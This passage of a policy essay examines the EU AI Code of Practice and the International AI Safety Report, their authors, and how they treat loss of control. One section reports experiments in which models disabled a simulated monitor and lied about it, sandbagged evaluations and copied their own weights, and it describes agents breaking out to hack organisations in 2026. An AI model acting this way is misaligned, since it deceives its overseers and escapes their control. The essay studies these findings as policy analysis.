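The Act does not specify tiers, safety margins or a minimum period for testing, so the chairs largely chose these details. They took the method from AI companies. Anthropic had published a policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed with their own. This is the strongest case for calling any part of the Code an American import, but the chairs imported only a way of managing risk. The legal duty to manage it was European, whereas the companies had been free to change or abandon their own policies.

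### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft, in March 2025, divided risks into those companies had to assess and those they could choose to assess, and put risks to fundamental rights in the second group. Eight people who had negotiated the AI Act, among them the three who had questioned the selection of the chairs, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty. They argued that the chairs had confused the test for whether the rules apply to a model, which depends partly on its capabilities, with the test for which risks the company has to assess. In their view, once the rules apply, the company has to assess every systemic risk, including risks to democracy and fundamental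 rights.

The chairs based their reply on the wording of Article 3(65), which covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. Much weaker systems can discriminate against job applicants, so ordinary discrimination may fall outside the definition even when it does great harm. On the text alone, the chairs have the stronger argument. But the AI Office's call for applicants had paraphrased the definition loosely, as if a risk could qualify because of its effects alone, which helps to explain the disagreement.

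The negotiators had a stronger case when they said the legislators had wanted companies to consider rights, because recital 110 explicitly mentions discrimination. But their quotation left out the middle of the recital, including the passages on control, weapons and cyberattacks. Both sides relied on only part of the recital's list of harms.

The final Code moved towards the critics' position. Companies must now consider five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and list any that could be systemic. They must take into account examples such as discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. The four specified risks are still treated more strictly, because a company must assess them even if its own search would not have found them. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations and signed the letter, welcomed the result with his colleague Michael McNamara. They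 said it balanced the demands of industry and civil society, including on fundamental rights, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*.

The criticism that the Code puts catastrophe first is partly right. This emphasis seems to come as much from a narrow legal definition written by legislators as from any chair's belief about extinction.

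### Companies for and against

Meta opposed the Code, though American companies might have been expected to welcome it if concern about catastrophe served them. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the draft's requirements unworkable in February 2025. In July he announced that Meta would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Opposition also came from European companies. That month more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying important parts of the Act.

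OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A critic could say that the chapter required little change from these companies, since several already had similar policies, and that it might burden smaller rivals more.

The narrower list of risks may also have helped the industry. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that negotiators protested on those grounds, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the separate workshops gave model makers better access to the chairs than civil society had. A company has less to do if it must look for four dangers instead of ten. This supports a weaker version of the critics' claim, that attention to catastrophe helps companies avoid other duties, but it does not explain why Meta rejected the duties that remained.

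### What the chairs asked for, and what followed

On the day the Code appeared, the chairs and vice-chairs of the Safety and Security chapter published a joint statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and said they had written it for only 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. They wanted the Commission to adjust this threshold because hundreds of models might soon pass it. They also asked for regular updates (perhaps every two years), a reporting channel for whistleblowers, and a team to follow developments in AI, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

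They did not mention extinction, but that is weak evidence of what they believe, since Bengio was one of them and the statement was about how to run a regulator.

The AI Board and the Commission approved the Code shortly before the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 (Partnership on AI, *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*). The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to restrict access to a model or fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Just before that date, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third of the number the chairs had asked for.

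The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, to help its staff recognise signs of loss of control.

The EU's AI rules faced their first test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations. The Commission opened an inquiry, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them, because it exempts models used only for research and development before their release. The Code applies more broadly, as its signatories agree to assess risks during development too.

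The Commission has since asked both companies how often their models broke out, whether this affected the EU and what they have changed. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three non-profits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their own models.

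### The scientific panel

The AI Act's scientific panel, which the European Commission appointed in June 2026, helped write the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its 60 members advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 47 EU nationals and two Americans. Four members had chaired or vice-chaired work on the Code: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and Castets-Renard.

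On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself. On 23 November it discussed loss of control again, along with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and wider effects on society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Commission's accounts record no collective position on extinction, but at least three members have individually signed the 2023 statement on it: Bengio, José Hernández-Orallo and Nicolas Moës, whom the panel nominated as its vice-chair. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is an Irish researcher who was the first executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

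## Europeans in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to limit that harm. It came out of the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to support it. The government first called it the "State of the Science Report", according to Counter Terror Business' *International AI expert panel unveiled*, and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Neither the sponsor nor the chair is American. Contributing to the report is weaker evidence of a person's own beliefs than signing the 2023 statement.

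### Who runs the report

Britain provides the report's secretariat and has agreed to continue until it has a permanent international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Of the 14 secretariat staff listed in 2026, nine work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and five for Bengio's institute, Mila.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing the report. Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say on the scope and wording. The Expert Advisory Panel, whose members come from governments and international bodies, comments on drafts and must meet at least twice for each report. The UK government said the rules drew on bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. But governments approve the summary of an IPCC report line by line, and no government has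 to approve any part of the AI safety report.

Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, but companies have reviewed drafts of the full reports. The reviewers in 2026 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government says that industry had no influence over the content in 2025, but also that the chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed".

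The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and had 75 contributors. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025 with 96. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second in February 2026, with more than 100. They narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out the earlier sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio explains that this avoids duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel. The change also resembles the narrowing that caused the dispute over fundamental rights in the Code.

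### The European contributors

The EU and six of its member states had nominees on the panel in 2026. Most of the posts below come from the UK government's July 2025 *International AI Safety Report* list.

- **European Union:** Juha Heikkilä, adviser for AI at the AI Office
- **France:** Jonathan Collas, who replaced Guillaume Avrin, the national coordinator for AI
- **Germany:** Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI)
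- **Ireland:** Aoife McLysaght, a geneticist and the government's science adviser, who replaced Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland
- **Italy:** Andrea Monti, a legal expert for the government's under-secretary for digital transformation
- **Netherlands:** Haroon Sheikh, a senior research fellow at the Scientific Council for Government Policy
- **Spain:** Nuria Oliver, director of the research institute ELLIS Alicante

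The United States still had a nominee in July 2025, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce, but had none on the 2026 panel. The panel is therefore hard to describe as a channel for American influence.

The author list of *International AI Safety Report 2026* has 92 names. The table counts each person once. It groups writers and advisers by where their institution is based, and panel members by the government or body that nominated them. It leaves out reviewers and the secretariat.

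| Role | EU | UK | US | Elsewhere or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and his two advisers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Writers | 5 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| Senior advisers | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 7 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Total | 17 | 16 | 21 | 38 |

The EU and the UK together account for 33 people, compared with 21 for the United States. But seven of the EU's 17 sat on the panel, which did not write the report, and only five of the report's 33 writers worked in the EU.

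Three of those five had leading roles. Carina Prunkl of Inria, the French computing research institute, was one of the two lead writers, alongside Stephen Clare, who is independent. Maksym Andriushchenko of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a Paris non-profit, each led a chapter. The other two were Philip Fox of the KIRA Center in Berlin and Lucia Velasco of Maastricht University. Ben Bucknall of Oxford also led a chapter.

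The senior advisers in the EU were Fredrik Heintz (Linköping), Susan Leavy (University College Dublin), Bernhard Schölkopf (Tübingen) and Gaël Varoquaux (Inria). Those in Britain were Nick Jennings (Loughborough), Helen Margetts (Oxford), John McDermid (York) and Gopal Ramchurn (Responsible AI UK). Advisers are grouped here by workplace, so the Dutch adviser Marietje Schaake counts under the United States.

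Some of the British writers belong to organisations with roots in effective altruism. Two work at Forethought in Oxford, which William MacAskill co-founded, and one works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute. Most of the other British writers work at universities or public research bodies.

### Loss of control in the 2026 report

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They trace the concern to Turing, Good and Wiener. Loss of control would occur only if AI systems could undermine human control, tended to use that ability harmfully, and people deployed them where they had the opportunity to do so.

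The relevant abilities include:

- making and carrying out long plans without help
- deceiving people
- working out what people believe and intend
- recognising when a test is under way
- getting around monitoring
- persuading people to act
- making copies of themselves and adapting to new conditions.

Experts do not agree on which combination would be enough, or at what level.

Researchers have found evidence of several of these abilities in laboratory experiments. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a test. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. If models do this in real safety tests, developers could release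 a dangerous model without knowing it.

The evidence on whether models can copy themselves is more mixed. In one study, researchers presented code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to a model as its own, and the model copied them to a new server. But when the UK AI Security Institute tested two models on the steps involved, they did better on some steps than on others. For example, models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

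Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control but are improving in relevant areas. This assessment of current systems is now out of date, because it relies on evidence published before December 2025, when agents often lost track of longer tasks. Agents can now work alone for much longer, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out the break-ins of summer 2026 after the report was published. Those incidents still fell well short of the permanent loss of control the report describes.

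### How the wording changed from 2025

Both full reports state that some experts take seriously "outcomes as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but they describe the disagreement about likelihood differently. In 2025, Bengio and his contributors described three groups of experts: those who thought loss of control implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity justified attention. The 2026 report describes only two groups, one that considers loss of control implausible and one that considers it likely enough to deserve attention because it could be so severe. Experts who think it likely presumably belong to the second group, but the 2026 report doesn't list them separately.

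The 2026 report explains the disagreement more fully. Some sceptics think AI will never have the necessary capabilities, while others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. People also disagree about how widely companies and governments will deploy AI in sensitive places such as power grids. The 2025 report focused on what systems could do and whether they would do it. The 2026 report added deployment as a third condition, which gives governments something they can control even if nobody can predict how models will behave.

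The International AI Safety Report described progress towards the relevant capabilities as "modest" in 2025, but a year later it said that models regularly recognised tests and had become better at finding loopholes in them. Neither edition estimates the probability of loss of control or counts the experts on each side, so it would be wrong to cite either as evidence of a scientific consensus that extinction is likely.

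### Weapons, cyberattacks and present harms

Loss of control takes up eight of the 52 pages in the 2026 chapter on risks, only one page more than any other risk. The section on malicious use covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. In one hacking competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

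The same part covers harms that are already happening, including fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Other parts of the chapter cover jobs and people's ability to think for themselves. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect of AI on overall employment, but other studies found falling employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations. In another study, clinicians who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. The report therefore gives little support to the idea that attention to catastrophe must exclude everything else, though by 2026 it no longer had a separate section on discrimination.

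### Taking part is not endorsing

The 2026 report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments that supported it. Bengio and colleagues add that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy. The rules excluded policy recommendations from the start. Readers do not always notice this. The International Institute for Sustainable Development, for example, headlined its summary *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, because the report's writers favour several layers of safeguards.

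The senior advisers hold very different views, so membership of the group doesn't show what someone believes about extinction. Hinton and Russell signed the 2023 statement, while Dietterich is the critic who declined to take the AI Impacts survey. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton has argued, together with Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers, that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades. Varoquaux co-wrote a 2024 paper criticising the industry's belief that bigger models are always better.

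The UK government expects panel members to share and promote the report's findings in their own countries, so they have some stake in the result. That role would be awkward for someone who dismissed the whole subject. At most, this suggests that European governments consider these risks worth examining.

Panel members can also have their disagreements printed in the report. The only ones in the interim report came from Seoighe, then Ireland's nominee, who objected that its tone was "excessively negative" and might lead policymakers to think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people receive, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint about the Code the following year. Neither full report has a page of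 differing views, though members may have disagreed without having it recorded.

Krüger has spoken most directly about the report in his own name. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), he called for a German AI safety institute to monitor the risks and advise the federal government. He said people still lacked "an airbag for AI", meaning a reliable mechanism to protect them before major damage occurs. He did not mention extinction. He also asked for more investment in AI research, which could benefit the centre he runs.

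Sheikh's best-known work on AI, *Mission AI*, is more sceptical of dramatic predictions. The 2021 report, which he co-wrote for the Dutch government's scientific council, compares AI to electricity and argues that society must first correct exaggerated hopes and fears about it. Extinction is not a main theme of that report or of Oliver's work on responsible AI.

### Overlap with the Code

Five of the 13 people who chaired or vice-chaired work on the Code were also named contributors to the Safety Report.

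| Name | Role in the Safety Report | Role in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Daniel Privitera | Lead writer in 2024 and 2025, adviser to the chair in 2026 | Vice-chair, technical risk mitigation |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Chair, governance of AI companies |
| Nuria Oliver | Panel member for Spain | Co-chair, transparency and copyright |
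| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | Vice-chair, transparency and copyright |

Markus Anderljung and Nitarshan Rajkumar had smaller roles. Anderljung informally reviewed the 2026 report, and the secretariat thanked Rajkumar for his help in 2025. All three people who led the Code's group on technical risk mitigation are therefore named in the Safety Report. Heikkilä, the EU's nominee, works for the office that appointed the Code's chairs.

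Bengio and Privitera worked on the Code and the report at the same time. They finished the first full report on 5 December 2024, between the Code's first draft in November and its second later in December. If the Code and the report both present loss of control as a serious risk, this is partly because the same people helped write both. Bengio and colleagues also mention the Code as a source of information about serious incidents, so a reader who follows the references from one document to the other may not be finding independent support.

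The overlap matters less for Oliver and Bommasani, whose group did not write the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It is also concentrated among people in leading roles. Of the 17 contributors counted under the EU, only Privitera and Oliver had chaired or vice-chaired work on the Code. Of the other 15, six were panel members, whose role was to comment, and nine were writers or senior advisers. One of those nine, Fox, works at Privitera's organisation.

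The Code and the Safety Report should therefore count as partly connected evidence. The AI Act is more independent of this group because its negotiators settled the recital on control problems before the interim report came out.
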